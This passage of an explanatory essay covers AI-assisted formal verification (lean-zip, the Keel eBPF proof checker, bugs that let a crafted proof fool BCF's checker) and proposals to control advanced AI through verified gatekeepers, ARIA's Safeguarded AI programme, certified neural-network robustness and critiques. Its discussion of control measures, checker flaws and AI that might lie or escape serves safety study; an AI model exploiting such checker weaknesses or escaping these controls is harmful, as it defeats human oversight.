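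Ye and colleagues agree with schildep that the need for a proof can push agents towards simple implementations. To test this, they propose running the same agents with and without the proof requirement. Their own results can't settle the question because every rewrite had to have a proof. The results do show that an agent can prove a simple, slow program first and make it faster afterwards.

### lean-zip

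lean-zip, the compression library that AI agents wrote and verified in Lean, shows how far such improvement can go. Its main theorem, that decompression reverses compression for any data smaller than one gigabyte, doesn't require the compressed file to be small, so a library that merely wrapped the data in the right format would satisfy it. Speed and compression both had to come from further work. Agents changed the code again and again, and kept a change only if the proof still held.

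Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, reports that lean-zip compressed 212 MB of test files in 4.57 seconds, 21% less time than the 5.77 seconds a Rust library took. Other highly optimised libraries were faster, and lean-zip used more memory. Lorica gives no time for zlib, the standard C library for the format, so the benchmark doesn't show how lean-zip's speed compares with that of the program most people would otherwise use. It does show that writing a program in Lean need not make it several times slower, if agents put enough effort into it.

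Using Lean also adds to what users have to trust, as the buffer overflow in its C++ runtime library showed. To store n bytes, the runtime requested 24 + n bytes of memory. 64-bit computers calculate this sum modulo 2⁶⁴, so for n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 it comes to only 23. The runtime reserved 23 bytes and then let the program read a practically unlimited amount of data into them. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the fault by declaring an enormous file size.

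### Keel, a proof checker inside Linux

The Linux kernel cannot include Lean's runtime, so Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, produced a verified C program for it. Linux lets users load small programs into the kernel through a system called eBPF, once the kernel has checked that they are safe. The check is cautious and rejects some safe programs. For example, a program might write n bytes to an 800-byte buffer and then up to 800 − n more after them. The total can't exceed 800, but the check establishes only that each amount is between 0 and 800, so it allows for a total of 1,600 and rejects the program.

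An earlier project, BCF, lets the user supply a proof that the program is safe, which a small checker in the kernel checks. The checker was about 5,000 lines of unverified C, and Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it. One rule for simplifying comparisons ignored overflow. In 8-bit arithmetic, 64 × 2 gives −128, which is less than 0 × 2, although 64 is not less than 0. A user can derive anything from one false equation like this, and Cai and colleagues built a 13-step proof that made the checker accept any claim of safety.

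Keel replaces this checker. Cai and colleagues wrote a simple version in Lean and proved that it accepts only valid proofs. They then described a C program of about 6,600 lines inside Lean and proved that it accepts a proof only if the simple version does, and that it never misuses memory. AI tools helped write the code and the proofs. The proofs about the C program are about 65,000 lines long, or about ten lines per line of code.

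Keel took about 23% less time than BCF's checker in total. Both took 12 to 13 microseconds on 98.6% of the proofs. On the rest, which are larger, Keel's median was 55 microseconds and BCF's was 110. Keel used 13 kilobytes of memory for a typical proof, against 10 for BCF's checker. There was no feature gap, as the two kernels gave the same verdict on all 1,588 program files in the test. If anything, the comparison favoured BCF's checker, which accepted some proof steps without checking them, including 7.2% of the steps in one set of files.

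Keel is fast mainly because of how it stores formulas. BCF's checker stores a new copy of a formula each time a rule produces it, so it has to compare two formulas piece by piece to tell whether they are equal. Keel stores each formula only once, so it can compare the two formulas' position numbers instead. It also keeps all formulas in one array instead of requesting memory for each.

Unlike Djinnlang's specifications, Keel's proofs also limit its running time. At the start, Keel sets one counter for work and one for memory, in proportion to the size of its input. It reduces the relevant counter before every operation whose work or memory use depends on the input, and rejects the user's proof if a counter would fall below zero. Cai and colleagues proved that this keeps time and memory at most proportional to the input's size, so an attacker can't stall the kernel with a small proof. Removing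 the counters made Keel about 2% faster on the ten largest proofs.

An unverified checker could store formulas in the same way, so Keel doesn't show that proof makes programs faster. It is evidence against generalising schildep's observation, since AI tools helped to write and verify a program that ran faster than its unverified rival. However, Cai and colleagues set the design and the theorems themselves, whereas schildep supplied only the specification and some early hints and left the rest to the agent. The tendency towards slow code may be strongest when nobody asks the agent for speed.

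## What the record implies for provably safe AI

With Keel, Linux can safely run a program from a stranger because the program comes with a proof that a small verified checker confirms. Some researchers want to control advanced AI in much the same way. The AI system would have to prove an action safe before taking it, so nobody would have to understand the system or trust its intentions.

### Proof as a condition for acting

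Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that building such systems is the only path to guaranteed control of AI that can match people at any task. However intelligent a system is, it cannot produce a valid proof of a false statement, and cheap hardware can check its proofs. They start from proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which software comes with a proof that it meets a specification. They want computer chips to refuse any program that lacks such a proof. Drones and DNA synthesis machines would also need a proof of safety to operate.

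They expect most programs on these chips to be ordinary code, because they consider the inner workings of neural networks too messy to verify. AI would discover a method, write code for it and prove the code correct, while people kept control of the specifications. In 2023 they thought the two hardest steps were writing code that meets a specification and proving that it does, and they gave seL4 as an example of how much labour this took. The xv6 proof and the Djinnlang programs show that AI has since made both steps far easier.

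*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, named the wider family of proposals. A guaranteed safe system has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof that an unacceptable effect never happens or that its probability stays below a limit.

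Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with early bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. They think guaranteed safe systems could plausibly remain competitive with AI systems without such guarantees.

### ARIA's change of plan

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme based on these ideas, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple launched it in 2024 to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper, a verified system that passes or blocks its outputs. ARIA reserved £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning the programme required.

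In late 2025 ARIA cancelled that part. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon exist anyway. ARIA then dropped a planned funding round for projects that control physical systems. The programme had assumed that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available, an assumption ARIA now considers false.

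Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, has succeeded Dalrymple as director. In the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely to come in time. The programme has moved the £18 million to tools that let AI agents write and check proofs. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes a further call for proposals, which opened in September 2026. Under that call, teams work in eight-week cycles and a central partner attacks each verified system. The programme ends in late 2027.

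ARIA says its belief in the original vision is unchanged. But its new money for applications goes mainly to proofs about software and hardware, where verification has the strongest record, and much less to proofs about how an AI system affects the world.

### The argument from cheaper proofs

The argument that falling proof costs will make guaranteed safe AI competitive depends on six premises:

1. A small program can check a proof cheaply, whoever or whatever wrote it.
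2. AI makes proofs cheap to produce.
3. Systems that come with proofs are nearly as fast and capable as systems without them.
4. People can write a specification that rules out the harms they care about.
5. The world model is right about everything the proof depends on.
6. Developers will accept whatever loss of speed or ability remains, or governments will make them accept it.

Verified software strongly supports the claim that proofs are easy to check, and since 2025 it has given good support to the claim that AI makes them easy to produce. How hard the other premises are to satisfy depends on whether one is verifying the ordinary software around an AI system, a checker for the system's outputs, or the neural network itself.

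### The software around an AI system

An AI model runs on servers, inside virtual machines, behind firewalls and encrypted connections. A bug in any of these could let an attacker steal the model or let an AI agent reach systems it should not. This software is similar to the kernels, hypervisors and cryptographic libraries that people have already verified, so their costs and running speeds are a fair guide.

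There is also some evidence that proofs of this kind stop real attackers. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had teams attack verified components in a programme called HACMS. According to Ammann, the components, which included seL4, held up under sustained attack on real systems, among them a manned helicopter. Dalrymple has suggested a verified firewall as a demonstration for ARIA's tools. It could protect power grids and water systems, which now use the internet for connections that once had their own wires.

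The size of modern software is the main obstacle. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimates, from limited data, that proof effort grows with the square of the amount of code. Linux has about 40 million lines, 4,000 times as many as seL4, so verifying it would take 16 million times as much work. Even if verifying a kernel like seL4 took only 8 person-years, Linux would take 128 million. The essay assumes that the most anyone might spend is 7,500 person-years, the estimated labour that had gone into the Linux kernel by 2008. Based on the 20 person-years that seL4 actually took, that would be enough to verify about 190,000 lines of code, or about 600,000 if AI made the work ten times faster.

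The essay considered a speed-up of 3 to 10 times most plausible over the next few years. The xv6 project seems to have exceeded that. By the same formula, a kernel of 6,657 lines would take about 9 person-years, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich spent at most about 0.56, roughly a sixteenth as much. AI accounts for only part of the speed-up, since the two are unusually expert and could build on more existing theory than seL4's team could. Dividing a system into small parts, as LionsOS's developers do, should also reduce the effort.

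For this target, the premises about cost and speed largely hold, and the specifications concern programs, which people can describe exactly. But the guarantee is limited, because a perfectly isolated AI system can still give harmful advice in the output its users are meant to read.

### A checker for an AI system's outputs

A gatekeeper can let a company use a powerful unverified model, because only the model's output needs to be verified. Dalrymple and colleagues deliberately leave open how the model was built. The technology to verify the output exists if that output is a program and the specification concerns only what the program does inside the computer. Keel checks most proofs in microseconds, so checking adds little delay.

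When an output affects the physical world, the loss comes from safe actions that the gatekeeper has to block. Suppose an AI system controls a heater in a tank that must never exceed 50°C. The tank is at 41°C, and the heater warms it by 2 degrees a minute, but the engineers know only that the rate is between 1 and 3. The gatekeeper must allow for 3, so it permits 3 minutes of heating, although 4.5 would be safe. If the engineers could rule out only rates above 9, it would permit just 1 minute. Linux's built-in check for eBPF programs has a similar weakness. It rejects some safe programs because it tracks too little information about them.

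Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls a model like this a sound overapproximation. The model's claims are true but imprecise, since it gives a range certain to contain the real value. The guarantee is therefore valid however vague the model is, but a vaguer model leaves the AI system less freedom to act.

Checking only a short way ahead reduces this loss. In one design that Ammann describes, an advanced controller runs the system while a simple, cautious one stands by. The gatekeeper has to prove only that the cautious controller could still bring the system back to safety after the next step or two, not that the advanced controller's whole plan is safe. For the tank, the cautious controller could switch off the heater. The design suits machines that can stop safely, but it doesn't help with outputs that nobody can take back, such as a published recipe for a poison.

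Errors in the world model also accumulate over time. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps according to the model, the probability that it is safe in reality is at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 0.1%, this is about 90% for 100 steps but 37% for 1,000. A better model or a shorter plan would improve these figures, but a more rigorous proof would not.

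### Why neural networks are hard to verify

Verifying the network itself would make it unnecessary to check each output separately. In the kind of network researchers most often verify, each artificial neuron only multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. But these networks are hard to verify because each neuron whose total could be either positive or negative doubles the number of cases to check.

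In one example, a network has one input x between −1 and 1. One neuron outputs x when x is positive, another outputs −x when x is negative, and each outputs zero otherwise. The network outputs 1.5 minus their sum, and the aim is to prove that this output is always positive. Interval bound propagation, the quickest method, calculates a range for each neuron separately. Each neuron can reach 1, so the lowest possible output appears to be 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, and the proof fails.

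In fact the two neurons can never both be active. An exact verifier shows this by splitting the problem into cases. The second neuron gives zero if x is positive, the first gives zero if x is negative, and the result is at least 0.5 either way. Two cases are enough here, but 50 neurons that might each be on or off could require 2⁵⁰ cases, about a million billion. Practical verifiers use branch and bound, which first calculates ranges quickly and splits a case only if its ranges are too loose.

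This often helps, but *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) explains that the problem is NP-complete and that exact methods can take time exponential in the size of the network. Researchers therefore train networks specifically to make the quick ranges tight enough to be useful. Like the designers of early verified kernels, they change the system to make the proof possible, and here the change reduces accuracy.

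### The accuracy lost to certification

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small pictures that a network must sort into ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Each pixel has colour values from 0 to 255. A picture counts as certified if the network classifies it correctly and a verifier proves that the answer would stay the same if each value changed by up to 2, or up to 8 in a harder test.

The usual way to make a network resist such changes is adversarial training, in which the trainer searches for alterations that fool the network and teaches it to classify them correctly. This search can miss some alterations. Certified training also penalises the network if the ranges from interval bound propagation would permit a wrong answer. The leading methods combine the two penalties:

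total = (1 − α) × penalty on attacks found + α × penalty from ranges

With α at zero, the network is accurate but hard to verify. With α at one, it is easy to verify but less accurate.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, the newest method in the table. AD-CERT trains a network to imitate the final scores of an adversarially trained one while keeping the ranges tight. De Palma's CC-Dist also learns from an adversarially trained network, but copies its internal features instead. All the networks in the table have the same seven-layer design. The first row shows De Palma's adversarially trained networks, whose certified figures cover only the first 500 test pictures.

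| Training method | Year | Accuracy, changes of 2 | Certified, changes of 2 | Accuracy, changes of 8 | Certified, changes of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 2026 | 88.2% | 1.2% | 78.2% | 0.0% |
| IBP (ranges only) | 2018 | 67.5% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| SABR | 2022 | 77.9% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 2023 | 78.8% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| CC-Dist | 2026 | 81.6% | 64.6% | 55.1% | 35.5% |
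| AD-CERT | 2026 | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |

For changes of 2, the gap in ordinary accuracy between adversarially trained and certified networks has shrunk from 21 percentage points to 7. For changes of 8, it has shrunk only from 30 points to 23, and the certified share has risen by about half a point since 2018. The figures for IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP come from a later study that reran all three with careful tuning, so the progress reflects better methods, not just more effort spent tuning them.

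The full gap is larger, because adversarial training reduces accuracy. Large networks trained in the ordinary way have exceeded 95% on CIFAR-10 for years, although attackers can easily fool them with changes this small. They also have a different design, so part of the gap in accuracy is unrelated to certification.

Certified networks do slightly worse against known attacks. When De Palma attacked both kinds with changes of up to 2, the adversarially trained network classified 73.3% of the pictures correctly, compared with 70.7% for the certified network, CC-Dist. Choosing the certified network would mean giving up some measured robustness in exchange for guarantees for the pictures it can certify.

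A different design may do better for larger changes. SortNet, whose structure limits how fast its output can change, reached 40.4% certified accuracy for changes of 8, well above every network in the table, and its ordinary accuracy was about the same as CC-Dist's. For changes of 2, its certified accuracy was only 56.9%.

All these networks are tiny by current standards, yet De Palma allowed the verifier up to 600 seconds per picture. On the much larger ImageNet collection, with pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels and changes of only 1, CC-Dist averaged 28.6% accuracy and 14.1% certified accuracy. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, says that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. He adds that a proof that treats the computer's rounded numbers as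 exact real numbers may guarantee nothing useful about the model that actually runs.

The property is also very modest, since proving that a picture of a cat keeps its label after a slight change in colour is a long way from proving that an AI system is safe. The premise that a system with a proof is nearly as capable as one without is currently false for neural networks, even on a small task with an exact specification.

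### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

A verifier might do better if it could use an explanation of how the network works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such explanations by identifying which parts of a network do which jobs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tests whether these explanations shorten proofs. It uses small one-layer transformers, simplified relatives of today's language models, that were trained to pick the largest number in a list.

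The goal was to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible list and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but the proof is extremely long. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, it has to cover 64⁴ lists, about 16.8 million, and each extra number in the list multiplies this by 64.

A shorter proof uses an explanation of how the network works, for example that it gives most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. The proof must show that the weights do this, and allow for the worst possible effect of anything the explanation leaves out. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation, and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. If the explanation is vague or wrong, the proof must make worst-case assumptions about more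 of the network's behavior, so the guaranteed minimum falls. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds, and found some evidence that understanding a network makes shorter proofs possible.

Small irregularities in the weights that no explanation covers limit the method most. Suppose 100 of them each push the answer up or down by 0.1. They mostly cancel out, so their combined effect is typically about 1. But a proof has to cover the case where they all push the same way, for a total of 10. If the right answer leads the nearest wrong one by 5, the network will almost always be right, yet the proof fails. These errors compound from layer to layer, so the problem would probably be worse in a deeper network.

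Gross and colleagues also failed to shorten the part of the proof about copying the number to the output by much. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour. That might scale further, but it would give up the main advantage of a proof, that it covers inputs chosen by an adversary. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that AI will eventually translate whole networks into ordinary code that people can verify. In 2024, research towards that goal had got as far as compact proofs about a network whose task can be written in one line of Python.

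Another approach is to have a network produce something that is easy to check. Ammann's programme is interested in neural certificates, such as a function that assigns a number to each state of a machine, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If a checker proves that every possible step lowers the number, the machine must settle down, however complicated its controller is. Such a function may be hard to find, but the checker will reject a wrong one. This approach suits controllers for physical machines better than chatbots, because nobody knows what number should fall during a conversation.

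### Harm and the physical world

Most criticism of guaranteed safe AI concerns the specification and the world model, not the resources that proof requires. Andrew Dickson, one of the critics Ammann answers, argues that proofs about an AI system in the physical world will apply only to simplified, uncertain descriptions of it. His example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that its onboard software had no internal bugs, but nobody proved that the spacecraft would land, or that a faulty transistor would not stop the software.

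James Fetzer made a related objection to all program verification in 1988, and Klein replied that every science uses models. This reply holds up well for computers, partly because chipmakers work hard to make each chip behave as its model predicts. Nobody builds human bodies or societies to a specification, so models of them are much worse. Dickson adds that even a perfect model would need detailed measurements of the starting conditions.

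Ammann agrees that the guarantees concern a model, but points out that the model needs to be sound, not complete. Proving that a temperature stays below 50 degrees doesn't require knowing the exact temperature or the position of every molecule. She also recommends monitoring the running system and switching to a safe backup if the measurements stop matching the model. In her view, any strategy for safe AI relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit.

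Her reply is convincing where people know reliable limits. A warehouse robot can avoid hitting workers without a theory of psychology. It can assume that a person may move in any direction at up to, for example, 3 metres per second, and keep far enough away. Proving that a chatbot never manipulates anyone is harder. A model that allows readers to react to a message in any way is sound, but no message is provably safe under it. To permit useful messages, the model must rule out some reactions, and nobody knows which ones it could safely exclude. A reader raised this problem in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* and asked what share of economically valuable work would remain if AI were confined to tasks that people can formally verify. That share matters more to competitiveness than the effort needed to produce a proof.

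Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI system that can reliably carry out dangerous plans must predict the world well, so good enough world models must be possible. This shows at most that the knowledge can exist, perhaps only inside a neural network in a form that people cannot inspect. They themselves expect a trade-off between accuracy and clarity in models of human behaviour. A plan can also succeed without a precise forecast if the system corrects its mistakes as it goes.

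*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also acknowledges that specifications are hard to write. To formalise the rule that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, engineers would have to define harm and predict what each piece of advice leads to. The paper ranks specifications from 0, for none, to 7, for a complete description of everything humans might want. Handwritten rules for limited properties, such as a guarantee that a robot avoids collisions, fall near the middle. Engineers routinely write such rules, and guaranteed safe AI seems most promising for these limited properties.

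For DNA synthesis, what engineers can verify today falls far short of a proof of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro want synthesis machines that operate only with such a proof. Hatfield-Dodds replies that proving new DNA harmless to humans would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Engineers could, however, verify today that a machine's software refuses every sequence on an official list of dangerous ones. This would prevent some attacks, but it would not stop someone from making a newly designed virus, which would not be on the list.

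Dickson also accuses the proponents of promising zero failure rates. Ammann calls this a false choice between certainty and mere estimates, because a proof can also show that the chance of failure is at most 1%. She is right about the 2024 paper, which allows for several kinds of guarantee. Dickson's criticism fits Tegmark and Omohundro better, since they present proof as a way to be sure that an AI system never lies or escapes.

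AI can help people write models and specifications as well as proofs. But Ammann accepts in the revised thesis that, as proofs become automatic, people will have to audit the specifications and assumptions most carefully. A vacuous specification is already a problem in a kernel, and it would be much harder to spot in a model of a hospital or an economy because there is no official manual to compare it with.

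### Who would accept a weaker system

Most users of verified software have given up little speed for it. Browser makers adopted verified cryptography that ran about as fast as the code it replaced. In Airbus's trials, code compiled with CompCert ran faster than the unoptimised code that was the alternative. Users of seL4 accept missing features, but *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* finds that seL4 seems to be used in only a few safety-critical applications.

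Verified software may go unused even when it has no serious performance problem. The same essay gives the example of miTLS, a verified program for secure web connections that took ten years to develop. Programs written for the popular library OpenSSL would need rewriting to use it, and few people have adopted it. The essay also notes that when somebody verifies a free library, all its users benefit, but the maintainers do most of the work.

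A company that sells a general AI model would be in a similar position. Its customers would notice every blocked answer, while the public would get much of the added safety. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit, verifiable software can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He also thinks that confining AI to safe tools would be unstable, because anyone could turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action to take next and having a robot carry it out.

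Ammann expects costs to fall as developers reuse world models and specifications for one AI system after another. Reuse has saved labour before, as when CompCert was quickly adapted to a second processor. But it doesn't restore lost accuracy or make a gatekeeper less cautious.

Tegmark and Omohundro would make proof of safety compulsory. They compare their plan with drug regulation, under which a company must satisfy experts that a medicine is safe before selling it. If every maker of powerful chips had to build in the proof requirement, all AI developers would face the same disadvantage, so none could gain by skipping the proof. This would require wide international agreement, which Ammann now thinks is less likely to come in time. Regulators can also be slow to recognise proofs. CompCert had been available for about 18 years before a maker of critical avionics software could claim credit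 for using it.

A customer would also need to know that the proof describes the system being sold. People can check a published proof about a program that runs on their own computer, but users of an online chatbot cannot see which program is answering them. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems, along with checking a proof without exposing a company's secrets.

Guaranteed safe AI has better prospects where operators would otherwise use no advanced AI. A grid operator that isn't allowed to hand control to an unverified model would compare a guaranteed one with its existing software and staff, much as Airbus compared CompCert with unoptimised code. The guaranteed system could be an improvement even if it were well behind the best unverified AI. ARIA has looked for such uses in the supply of medicines. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in that industry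 and is now building and testing systems with industrial partners.
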